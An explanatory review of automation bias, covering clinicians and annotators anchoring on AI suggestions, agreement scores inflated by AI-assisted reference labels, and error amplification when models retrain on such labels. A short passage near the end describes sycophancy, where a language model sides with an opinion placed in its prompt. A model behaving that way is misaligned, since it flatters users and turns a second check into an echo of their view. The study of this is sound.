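weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has given the AI a weight of 0.5. Across all the images, a regression gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

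A weight near one half can be sensible, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates reduces error. Giving weight to bad estimates is a problem. Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts relied less on the AI when its estimates were poor, but still moved towards them.

The regression may overstate how far the experts moved, because nobody made a second estimate without the AI. Even if an expert ignored the AI altogether, the regression would give the AI's figure some weight. The AI's figure and both of the expert's estimates are rough guesses at the same true percentage, so the AI's figure would help to predict the expert's second estimate.

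Small shifts matter most near a cut-off. One kind of DNA sequencing requires at least 25 percent tumour cells, and in 67 of the 560 aided estimates the experts switched to the same side of that threshold as the AI. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected an error and 38 introduced one. Yet the aided estimates had a lower mean error overall, 11.7 percentage points instead of 13.6 without the countdown and 12.2 instead of 15.3 with it. Some of that improvement could come from practice, since everyone worked alone first.

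Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. The rate must be higher among the estimates where the expert was right and the AI was wrong, since harmful switches can happen only there. On the other hand, some experts might have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one on a second look without any AI.

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but the cases were so few and the errors so scattered that this difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a heavy caseload, as Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) acknowledged when they first reported the experiment in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure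 in Computational Pathology*.

In the best-known radiology experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories suggested by a simulated AI. These categories are the standard grades for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

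| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the 80 percent is the radiologists' accuracy when given correct advice, though readers of this study often take it to be their unaided accuracy. The experiment shows that the radiologists' answers depended heavily on the suggestions, but these figures cannot show how many of the errors they would have made alone.

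People anchor on advice from other people as well as from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Similarly, clerks at Statistics Sweden left their colleagues' wrong codes unchanged.

### When the AI marks nothing

An AI can also mislead a reader by leaving a tumour unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues showed 20 British readers a set of mammograms with 30 cancers. For each cancer, the CAD program had marked the right place, only wrong places, or nothing. The readers did so badly that the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without the program's output.

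| Program's output on the cancer | Cancers recalled with the output | Cancers recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 21% | 46% |

Many of these cancers were hard to see, since even the second group recalled fewer than half of the unmarked ones. Six were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33 percent of the remaining unmarked cancers with the program and 54 percent without it.

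The researchers did not assign readers at random, so the first group may have been more reluctant to recall women in general. It recalled somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women. But a general reluctance would not readily explain why the gap between the groups was larger for unmarked cancers (25 points) than for correctly marked ones (9 points).

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no prompts, or they may have noticed something suspicious and then taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that it was harmless. The second would be a form of anchoring, with readers treating the unmarked image as a proposed answer of "normal". Readers had been told to examine the films before looking at the program's output, but this evidently did not prevent the problem.

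Eye tracking can help separate these explanations. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 screening examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This supports the attention explanation, although readers may also look away sooner because they have decided a feature is harmless.

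### The effort of correcting and the growth of trust

Beck and colleagues tested effort and trust directly, in an experiment with 2,784 American online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves so they could control which ones were wrong. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

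Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra work led the second group to make fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Neither score is much better than the 57 percent a worker would have scored by calling every figure wrong.

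Extra work therefore changed the kind of error more than the number of errors. This matters for circular reliance because only the wrong figures that workers accept can pass the AI's mistakes on to the next model. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones the first group rejects, so that rejecting an answer creates no extra work for the person judging it.

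Legal concerns, as well as effort, can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI. In a study of brain scans by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, two radiologists said they would feel legally compelled to follow up an AI's finding even if they doubted it.

To test learned trust, Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect. This had no noticeable effect on how workers treated the other seven. Three examples may be too few to change people's minds, particularly if they already have firm views about AI. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference either, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or the workers were already trying hard.

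The workers' attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier, did predict their performance. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and every worker saw AI suggestions, so the enthusiasts might have made more mistakes than the sceptics even without the suggestions.

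The medical experiments are less informative about learned trust because everyone who used the AI had first been given reason to trust it. Dratsch and colleagues started every radiologist with ten correct suggestions, so there was no comparison group without that experience. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, the readers who used the program had worked with it in the earlier trial, where it missed at most about a third of the cancers. It missed two thirds in the new set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial. They clearly had not noticed how much worse it was, but the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more careful without their earlier experience.

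### Does experience protect readers?

Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial AI. The AI produced at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Before starting, the radiologists saw five examples of correct AI findings and were told to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

The three inexperienced radiologists gave 30 ratings of places the AI had wrongly marked as aneurysms. Without the AI's marks, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of those ratings. With the marks, they were certain in 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certain ratings to 14, a change that could be due to chance. The three very experienced radiologists gave 19 certain ratings both times.

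But the inexperienced radiologists also gained the most when the AI was right. They found 69 percent of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it, while the other two groups found at least 94 percent without it. People who know less have good reason to take more advice, but they may also be less able to recognise bad advice. Beck and colleagues saw something similar with their online workers, who caught 82 percent of errors in the digits of a figure but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

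Other experiments suggest that experience reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the AI from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.51 and fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Kiani and colleagues report that wrong predictions harmed the judgement of pathologists at every level of experience, including specialists in the digestive system.

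Kim and colleagues' result for experts is therefore the exception, and it comes from three people who faced only false alarms. The study did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many readers in the study assumed that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might miss.

Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal output. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

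### Weighing the gains against the losses

Marks can mislead readers on some cases and still improve their accuracy overall. Suppose readers are right on a proportion U of cases when they work alone, R when they see a correct mark and W when they see a wrong one. The marks raise overall accuracy only if the AI is right more often than

(U − W) / (R − W)

The denominator is again the coherence index, calculated from successes instead of failures. In Kiani and colleagues' study, U was 91.7 percent for the easier liver tumours, R was 98.2 and W was 65.4, so the model had to be right more than 80 percent of the time to help. For grade 3 tumours the threshold was 71 percent, because unaided pathologists had more room to improve. Overall, the model was right 84 percent of the time, not far above these thresholds, and it helped very little. The pathologists got 790 of 880 diagnoses right alone and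 804 with the model, a difference that could be due to chance.

This also means that the damage in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong, and many of the experiments used unusually high error rates. Kim and colleagues put false alarms in half of their scans, but estimate that a typical system would raise them in about 16 percent of scans in ordinary use. The National Health Service readers' detection rate fell by 32 percentage points on cancers the AI missed. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, a drop of that size would make readers miss about 3 more cancers in every 100, and they would need to find about an additional 4 percent of the other 90 to compensate.

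It is less clear how a realistic error rate would change the effect of each wrong mark. Readers who keep seeing errors may become suspicious, so an AI that rarely fails could mislead them more when it does. But when researchers pick cases because an AI got them wrong, they probably end up with hard cases, and readers are more willing to take advice on those. Readers in an experiment also know that their mistakes won't harm a patient, and they often lack the clinical history that might lead them to question the AI.

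Most of the pathology and radiology reader experiments described here were small, with between 8 and 28 people seeing the AI's output. Sánchez rates the evidence that wrong suggestions and missing prompts harm readers as a signal from single studies, and notes that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits. Still, the direction of the effect is consistent across both fields, with real and simulated systems. Its size in everyday practice is unknown.

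An AI's marks might also affect people's judgement when they later work without them. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI. In the three months before, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they still performed without AI. Differences between the patients or the seasons could explain the drop. But if using AI caused it, a blind read by someone who normally works with AI will be a weaker check than it would have been before they started using AI.

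## Why agreement stops being evidence when the reference labels were AI-assisted

No laboratory test can settle whether a post is hateful or a speaker sounds hopeful, so researchers rely on agreement. If several people who work separately keep choosing the same label, something in the item probably led them to it. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasoning in *ALTRA-TEST*, which is that agreement above chance among independent annotators suggests that the task is well defined and that the labels carry a shared signal. This reasoning depends on the annotators being independent. Annotators who have all seen the same AI suggestion have a second reason to agree, whether or not the suggestion is correct.

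Even before AI, agreement didn't prove that labels were correct. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes classroom observers who count students as engaged only if they raise their hands. The observers may agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who is following quietly. Their shared error comes from the instructions, so anyone can find it by reading them. Errors from an AI's suggestions are harder to find because they can differ from one item to the next.

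### How suggestions raise agreement without raising accuracy

Suppose five annotators and an AI sort posts into hateful and harmless, and half of the posts are hateful. Each of the six labels 80 percent of the posts correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. Then the annotators start seeing the AI's labels. Each accepts the AI's label without thought on a random half of the posts and judges the other half as before.

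| | Annotators work alone | Annotators see the AI's labels |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 76% |
| An annotator agrees with the AI | 68% | 84% |
| The majority of five is right | 94% | 86% |
| The AI agrees with the majority | 77% | 93% |

Individual accuracy has not changed, but every measure of agreement has gone up. The majority label has become less accurate because the annotators now copy some of the same mistakes. Grading the AI against the majority label also gives a misleading result. The AI's true accuracy is 80 percent throughout, but it looks slightly lower when measured against the unassisted panel, which makes errors of its own, and much higher when measured against the assisted panel.

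Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. Chance would produce 50 percent agreement in both columns, so kappa rises along with raw agreement, from 0.36 to 0.52 between two annotators and from 0.36 to 0.68 between an annotator and the AI. On a traditional scale that Thomas and colleagues cite, the second increase is from "poor" to "substantial".

Other agreement measures are also calculated from the finished labels alone, so a reader has to find out separately how people produced those labels. This is true of Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle many annotators and missing labels, and of Gwet's AC1, which some researchers prefer when one label is much more common than the other, since kappa can then be low despite high raw agreement. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports an AC1 of 0.76 among three people who labelled chatbot replies for social bias without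 access to one another's judgements, and 0.70 between their majority label and an AI judge. These figures mean more than they would if the three had conferred, although all three co-wrote the paper and followed the same guidelines as the AI.

People can also influence each other. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), two annotators who had not seen an AI grader's labels reached a kappa of 0.81, but only after discussing the cases they disagreed on. The paper warns readers not to treat this as agreement between independent annotations.

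Agreement can also rise for legitimate reasons. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models first with individual human coders and then with the coders' majority vote. The switch raised alpha by 0.08 on average, though the models' labels were the same. In the example above, the equivalent switch raises agreement from 68 to 77 percent because a majority vote removes some of the annotators' random errors. The further rise from 77 to 93 percent occurs because the annotators copy the AI. Readers can't tell from a published score which kind of increase it includes.

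### GPT-4's score before and after people saw its suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of this effect, from a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers (the abstract of the conference version gives 350). The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, such as "Employers" when someone mentioned their workplace as a factor in a health decision. GPT-4 had labelled every excerpt once before the annotators began.

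Annotators in the control condition saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three ways: as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list under a heading that said the tags came from AI, or as answer options already highlighted on the form. Each annotator took part in only one condition. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label entered the reference standard if at least three of them chose it.

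The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators had also chosen. The ranges in the table cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels chosen by at least 3 of 5 annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels chosen by at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| Suggested labels chosen by all 5 | 8% | 28–38% |
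| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Reviewers were unanimous most often, at 38 percent, when the options were highlighted in advance. In a normal project, a research team would see only the right-hand column, and might take unanimous support from five people as strong evidence for a label.

*F1* is a common score for how well a model's labels match a reference standard. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's labels that the model found:

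F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose a model applies the label "Employers" to 20 excerpts and unassisted annotators apply it to 10, with 8 excerpts in common. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53. If seeing the model's suggestions leads the annotators to add the label to 6 more of the model's 20 excerpts, precision rises to 14/20, recall to 14/16 and F1 to 0.78, even though the model's labels are the same.

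GPT-4's F1 was 0.79 when measured against labels from annotators who saw the plain list of its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues repeated that condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The increase varied widely between labels. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for identifying health education and support from community organisations. It stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic, probably because unassisted people had already mostly agreed with GPT-4 on that label.

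The usual precautions did not prevent any of this. People reviewed every label, the reference standard required a majority of five, and each annotator had to answer two questions testing basic understanding of the task. Annotators failed 11.6 percent of these checks, with no significant difference between conditions. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident that they understood the task. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 without, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for some of the difference.

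These were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might have resisted more. A small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found much less influence. Two annotators checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 short texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50 percent longer. They then went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. With only two people and 40 texts, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

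### Different labels or worse ones?

GPT-4's low score in the control condition does not prove that it labelled badly. The crowdworkers often disagreed with each other, and a noisy reference standard makes any model look worse. Suggestions might also have drawn their attention to themes they would have missed. The team behind *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of texts labelled with attributes of the speaker, found several examples that a language model had identified correctly and people had overlooked. (That team showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own.)

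Schroeder and colleagues accept that it may not be a problem in itself if people's labels shift towards a model's. They offer two explanations for the original gap between GPT-4 and the crowd. People may apply subjective labels inconsistently, in which case a model could help. Or the model may apply a category differently from people, so that the assisted labels measure a different concept under the same name. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, better than either matched the unassisted crowd. This fits both explanations, because the models could be more consistent than people, or they could apply the categories in a similar way that differs from people's.

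The experiment can't settle the question because it didn't compare the two sets of crowd labels with a third standard. Local community workers had written the categories and used them to label conversations, so their labels might have served as that standard. Without such a comparison, a score of 0.79 mostly measures how far people went along with the model. A researcher who cites high agreement among assisted annotators needs separate grounds for believing that the model's reading of each category is better.

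"Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions in the control condition, with 4 occurrences. When annotators saw GPT-4's list, it had 19 occurrences and tied for second place. A health department counting motives to plan a vaccination campaign could reach a different conclusion from the same conversations, depending on whether its annotators had seen the list.

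Assisted labels can also lose information even when the majority label is right. Omar and colleagues distinguish projects that need one answer per item from projects that study the disagreement itself. If people from different backgrounds disagree about whether a joke is hateful, a company may want to know that, and showing them all the same suggestion can remove the disagreement from the data.

### Why more reviews can make a wrong label look certain

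Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse when it helps to ask more people to check a doubtful label. They model a labelling platform that holds a provisional label and can buy more evidence before accepting it. The platform can ask another reviewer, human or AI, to pass or fail the provisional label, which resembles dependent verification. It can also obtain a fresh label and compare the two, which resembles independent verification.

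Reviewers may share a bias. For example, they may all tend to prefer the longer of two chatbot answers, whether or not it is better. If the reference label favours the longer answer, repeated agreement with it could mean that the label is correct or that the reviewers share the bias.

In a simplified version of their model, 80 of 100 held labels are correct, and reviewers pass a correct label 80 percent of the time. Ten of the wrong labels are plain errors, which reviewers pass only 20 percent of the time. The other ten fit the shared bias, so reviewers pass them 80 percent of the time too.

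A platform that assumes its reviewers err separately will treat all 20 wrong labels as plain errors. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a label is correct by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The starting odds are 4 to 1, so five passes bring them to 4,096 to 1. A platform that allows for the bias reaches a different result:

| Passes in a row | Confidence if the platform assumes separate errors | Confidence if it allows for the shared bias |
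|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 88.9% |

Five passes rule out nearly all the plain errors. But the ten biased labels pass as often as the correct ones, so the ratio of correct to biased labels is still 80 to 10, and no number of passes can raise confidence that a label is correct above 88.9 percent.

An occasional failed review won't correct the first platform's mistake. Reviewers will pass one of the biased labels in about 80 of every 100 reviews, and each failure cancels only one pass, so the platform's confidence in the wrong label approaches 100 percent as reviews accumulate. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever bias makes reviewers pass a wrong label more often than they fail it.

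Suppose that after five passes, a platform asks someone who doesn't share the bias and is right 80 percent of the time to label the item from scratch. If the fresh label matches the existing label, the second platform's confidence rises from 89 to 97 percent. If it differs, confidence drops to 67 percent. If another fresh label also differs, confidence drops to 33 percent. The first platform would still be 99.6 percent sure after both disagreements.

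Yang and colleagues prove that when reviews can't separate the two explanations, a fresh label provides useful evidence on average, unless the bias distorts fresh labels as much, relative to their reliability, as it distorts reviews.

These proofs assume that an item has only two possible labels, that the bias stays the same throughout the reviews of that item, and that reviewers' judgements are independent given the bias and whether the label is correct. The platform must also know how reliable and how biased each kind of judgement is. This is the hardest condition to meet, since the second platform in the example knew that exactly half of its wrong labels fitted the bias. The perfect tie between biased and correct labels is also a special case. If reviewers passed the two kinds at slightly different rates, enough reviews would distinguish them, though it could take a very large number.

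Yang and colleagues found that, on the difficult part of LLMBar, a test of how well AI judges choose the better of two answers, later judgements supported 68.8 percent of the correct initial choices and 68.5 percent of the incorrect ones. An additional vote of support was therefore almost no evidence that the initial choice was correct.

Their own test of the method was small, and all of its reviewers were AI models. They gave the models a misleading background account along with some factual claims. On 40 test claims, the method that tracked the shared bias made no errors, and the version that assumed the reviewers' errors were independent made one. One claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*, which the background account put one day too late. A reviewing model supported the wrong date, and so did the model that supplied a fresh label, because it had read the same account. The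 system recovered the right date only when a third model, which had not seen the account, looked up the evidence itself. A fresh label therefore helps only if whoever provides it has seen neither the earlier label nor the source of the bias.

### Pathology labels made with algorithmic help

*Artificial Intelligence in Ovarian Cancer Histopathology* (2023) explains that PROBAST, a tool for assessing the risk of bias in medical prediction studies, includes a check on whether researchers set the correct labels independently of any model's output. Datasets such as PanNuke, in which pathologists corrected a model's output, fail this check. How much this matters depends on how well experts correct the output.

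Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, tested this by planting errors. Ten experts labelled cells in microscope images from animals, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, by correcting proposed labels. They knew a computer had generated the proposals but not that the researchers had altered some of them.

In the hardest task, the experts looked for mitoses, which are dividing cells that help to grade a tumour. The researchers had deleted 20 percent of the true mitoses from the proposals and added an equal number of false ones. The experts left about 77 percent of the false mitoses in place, though they had marked only about 19 percent of those same cells as mitoses when they worked alone. They were also less likely to notice the deleted mitoses than when they worked alone. They restored 41 percent of the easiest to spot, compared with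 the 66 percent they had found without help.

Even so, the experts' overall accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.70. Much of this gain comes from the study's design, because the researchers built the proposals from the same labels they used as the correct answers. Someone who accepted every proposal without looking would have matched 80 percent of the true mitoses. A real model that was wrong about a fifth of the mitoses could still improve labels as poor as the experts' unaided ones, but most of its mistakes would remain in the finished dataset.

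The other two tasks show when AI proposals do less damage. Diagnosing asthma in horses involves counting five types of cell that look clearly different. The experts corrected 78 percent of the cells labeled with a wrong type, compared with 86 percent that they had classified correctly alone, and their average time per image fell from 106 seconds to 15. The third task was to grade cells by how much iron they contained after bleeding in the lungs. The experts corrected 57 percent of the wrong grades, close to the 59 percent that they had graded correctly alone. But they restored only 10 percent of the cells that the researchers had deleted, compared with 28 percent that they had found alone. Proposals therefore distorted the labels least when errors were easy to see, but could still lead experts to overlook missing cells even when they had little effect on grading.

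Marzahl and colleagues also welcome the finding that the experts' scores became more alike. In the asthma task, the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 without help and from 0.82 to 0.86 with it. Consistency is valuable in medicine, but the narrower range is weak evidence that the labels are better, because shared proposals make experts more consistent whether the proposals are right or wrong. The researchers also trained a classifier on the assisted labels and found no loss of accuracy. They suggest that this may be because they had added and deleted equal numbers of mitoses, and a real model's errors may not balance in that way.

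In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) warn that semi-automatic labelling can introduce bias and recommend monitoring it. Marzahl's experts were monitoring it, but they missed most of the false mitoses. Homeyer and colleagues also recommend using several annotators from different hospitals, which would help more if they didn't all see the same proposals.

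A more reassuring case is NuCLS, a collection of more than 220,000 labelled cell nuclei from breast cancers. In *NuCLS*, Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022) had pathologists and medical students or graduates label one set of images without suggestions and then again with them, which let the team compare each person's two sets of labels. Pathologists largely agreed with themselves (kappa 0.87), so the suggestions can't have changed many of their classifications. Kappa was 0.74 for the non-pathologists, but some of their changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody labelled the images twice without suggestions.

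The non-pathologists' combined labels also moved closer to the pathologists' labels, from 0.92 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Amgad and colleagues conclude that the suggestions improved the non-pathologists' work, which is plausible. But the pathologists who provided the reference labels for the assisted images appear to have seen the same suggestions, and this alone could have brought the two groups' labels closer.

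*Improved statistical benchmarking of digital pathology models using pairwise frames evaluation* (2023) points out that comparing a model with pathologists is unfair if those pathologists were also on the panel that set the correct labels. Separate panels are not enough when the labels were AI-assisted. If the panel that set the labels saw the model's output and the comparison pathologists did not, the model starts with an advantage over them.

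## How human marks return to the AI, and what repeated retraining does

When a reviewer accepts an AI's mistake in one case, the mistake can spread to later cases if the reviewer's answer returns to the AI. The answer can return when developers train the next model on the reviewer's labels, when the images or documents a model reads contain traces of what a person thought of them, or when someone puts a person's verdict into a language model's prompt.

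### Labels, ink and prompts

Human marks return to the AI most directly as training labels, which both PathologyWatch and the PanNuke team used. A model can exaggerate what it learns from labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives an example from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and the people taking part. The labels identify the cook as a woman in 67 percent of the cooking photographs, but a model trained on the collection does so in 84 percent. If an earlier AI has nudged annotators towards one answer, the next model may favour that answer even more than they did.

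Human judgement can also reach a model through its input. Pathologists circle suspicious tissue on glass slides in ink, dermatologists draw on the skin before an operation, and a hospital may give an AI the patient's earlier reports along with a new scan. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, measured how ink affected a neural network for recognising melanoma. The network was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, then cropped the marks out of the photographs.

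| Photographs | Melanomas recognised, out of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

Doctors often mark lesions they plan to remove, so melanomas in the training images may have had ink beside them more often than moles did. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned this association, and maps of what influenced its scores highlighted the ink. The marks raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so the network could still rank the lesions fairly well. The AUC, which is the chance that a random melanoma scores higher than a random mole, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922.

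In the experiment, every lesion received ink, so the ink carried no information. In a clinic, doctors mostly mark what already worries them, so a network that responds to ink would look accurate partly because the ink reflects the doctor's suspicion. It would be a poor second check on that doctor, even if it had never seen a written diagnosis.

A language model can be given the human opinion explicitly, for example if an organisation pastes a reviewer's verdict into the prompt and asks the model whether it agrees. This is dependent verification with the roles reversed, because the person is now clerk A and the model is clerk B. AI researchers call a model's tendency to side with a user's stated opinion *sycophancy*.

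In a test by Yang and colleagues, a misleading background account led models to the wrong date for *The Hobbit*, which shows that text in a prompt can sway a model's judgement. A reviewer's verdict might have a stronger or weaker effect. An organisation can measure that effect in its own system by running the same items without a verdict, with a correct one and with a wrong one. This is easier than testing people, because a model doesn't remember earlier runs unless someone includes them in the prompt.

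Circular reliance can also occur within a single case, without retraining, when a prompt includes the human reviewer's verdict. If the reviewer reached that verdict by accepting the AI's first answer, the model is checking its own answer, presented as a person's.

### A simple model of the retraining loop

Retraining takes longer, but it can carry an error through many generations of models. A little algebra shows how far the error can grow. Let *h* be the percentage of items that people would flag if they worked alone, and *m* the percentage that the current AI flags. Reviewers see the AI's output, so their labels are a mixture of the two, with a weight *a* on the AI:

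labels = (1 − a) × h + a × m

Developers then train a new AI on these labels. Training adds a small bias *b*, perhaps because the developers chose a threshold that avoids missing anything:

next m = labels + b

The AI stops changing when the next *m* equals the current one. Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for *m* gives:

m = h + b / (1 − a)

Suppose people alone would flag 30 percent of items, the labels give the AI's judgment a weight of 0.8 and people's own judgment a weight of 0.2, and each round of training adds 2 percentage points to the AI's flag rate. The AI eventually flags 30 + 2/0.2 = 40 percent of items, which is 10 points more than people alone would flag.

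If reviewers label a quarter of the items blind, the AI influences only the other three quarters. Its overall weight therefore falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the excess halves to 5 points.

The table follows both cases, starting from a first model trained on unaided labels. The last column shows what happens without the training bias if an earlier fault has left the AI flagging 40 percent.

| Rounds of retraining | a = 0.8, b = 2 | a = 0.6, b = 2 | a = 0.8, b = 0 |
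|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0% | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 33.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 34.9% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 37.4% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 35.0% | 31.1% |
| Eventually | 40% | 35% | 30% |

Without the bias, the AI drifts back to the human rate, so feedback alone need not amplify an error, but it does make the error last longer. With a weight of 0.8, a third of the original excess remains after five rounds, whereas an AI trained only on unaided labels would have lost it after one. The effects of random biases also persist. If *b* varies from round to round with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the AI's rate varies around 30 percent with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points.

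The weight *a* matters most when reviewers accept nearly everything. With *b* still at 2 points, the excess is 20 points if *a* is 0.9 and 40 points if *a* is 0.95. If *a* is 1, the labels no longer contain any human judgement and nothing limits the excess, which grows by 2 points every round. A small number of independent labels could therefore help a lot when reviewers almost always agree with the AI.

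The developers may not notice any of this. When the AI has settled at 40 percent, the labels flag 38 percent, so comparing the two shows an excess of 2 points instead of 10. The measured excess is also 2 points in every earlier round, so the AI appears stable while it is getting worse.

Marzahl and colleagues' experiment with planted errors gives a rough estimate of *a*. The proposals raised the share of false mitoses that experts marked from 19 to 77 percent. That is 72 percent of the way from 19 to 100, so the proposals had a weight of about 0.72, which would multiply a training bias by 3.5. For the deleted mitoses that were easiest to spot, the weight was only about 0.38, which would multiply the bias by 1.6. The same pipeline can therefore preserve some kinds of error much more than others.

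The algebra also assumes that the bias stays the same size. If the bias grows as the labels get worse, the AI's figure can keep rising instead of levelling off, even though people still contribute. Suppose training adds the usual 2 points plus a quarter of a point for every point by which the labels exceed 30 percent. With a weight of 0.8, this extra bias exactly cancels the pull of the human judgements, and the AI's figure rises by 2 points a round for as long as the pattern holds.

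### Where the bias comes from

Taori and Hashimoto proved a more general result about AI systems that learn from their own output. Their motivating example was photographs on the internet, where some users write their own tags and others accept a model's automatic ones. Developers later collect both for training. In each round, the dataset keeps all its old examples and gains new ones, some labeled by humans and others by the latest model.

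The proof concerns a chosen measure of bias, such as the share of doctors that a model labels as nurses. If training never moves this measure by more than δ from its value in the training data, and δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the total excess can never be larger than:

(new human labels + new model labels) / new human labels × δ

With four model labels for every human one, the multiplier is 5, which equals 1/(1 − *a*) when *a* is 0.8. The formula gives a maximum because training might raise the measure in one round and lower it in another. The simpler model reaches its full excess because its bias is always in the same direction.

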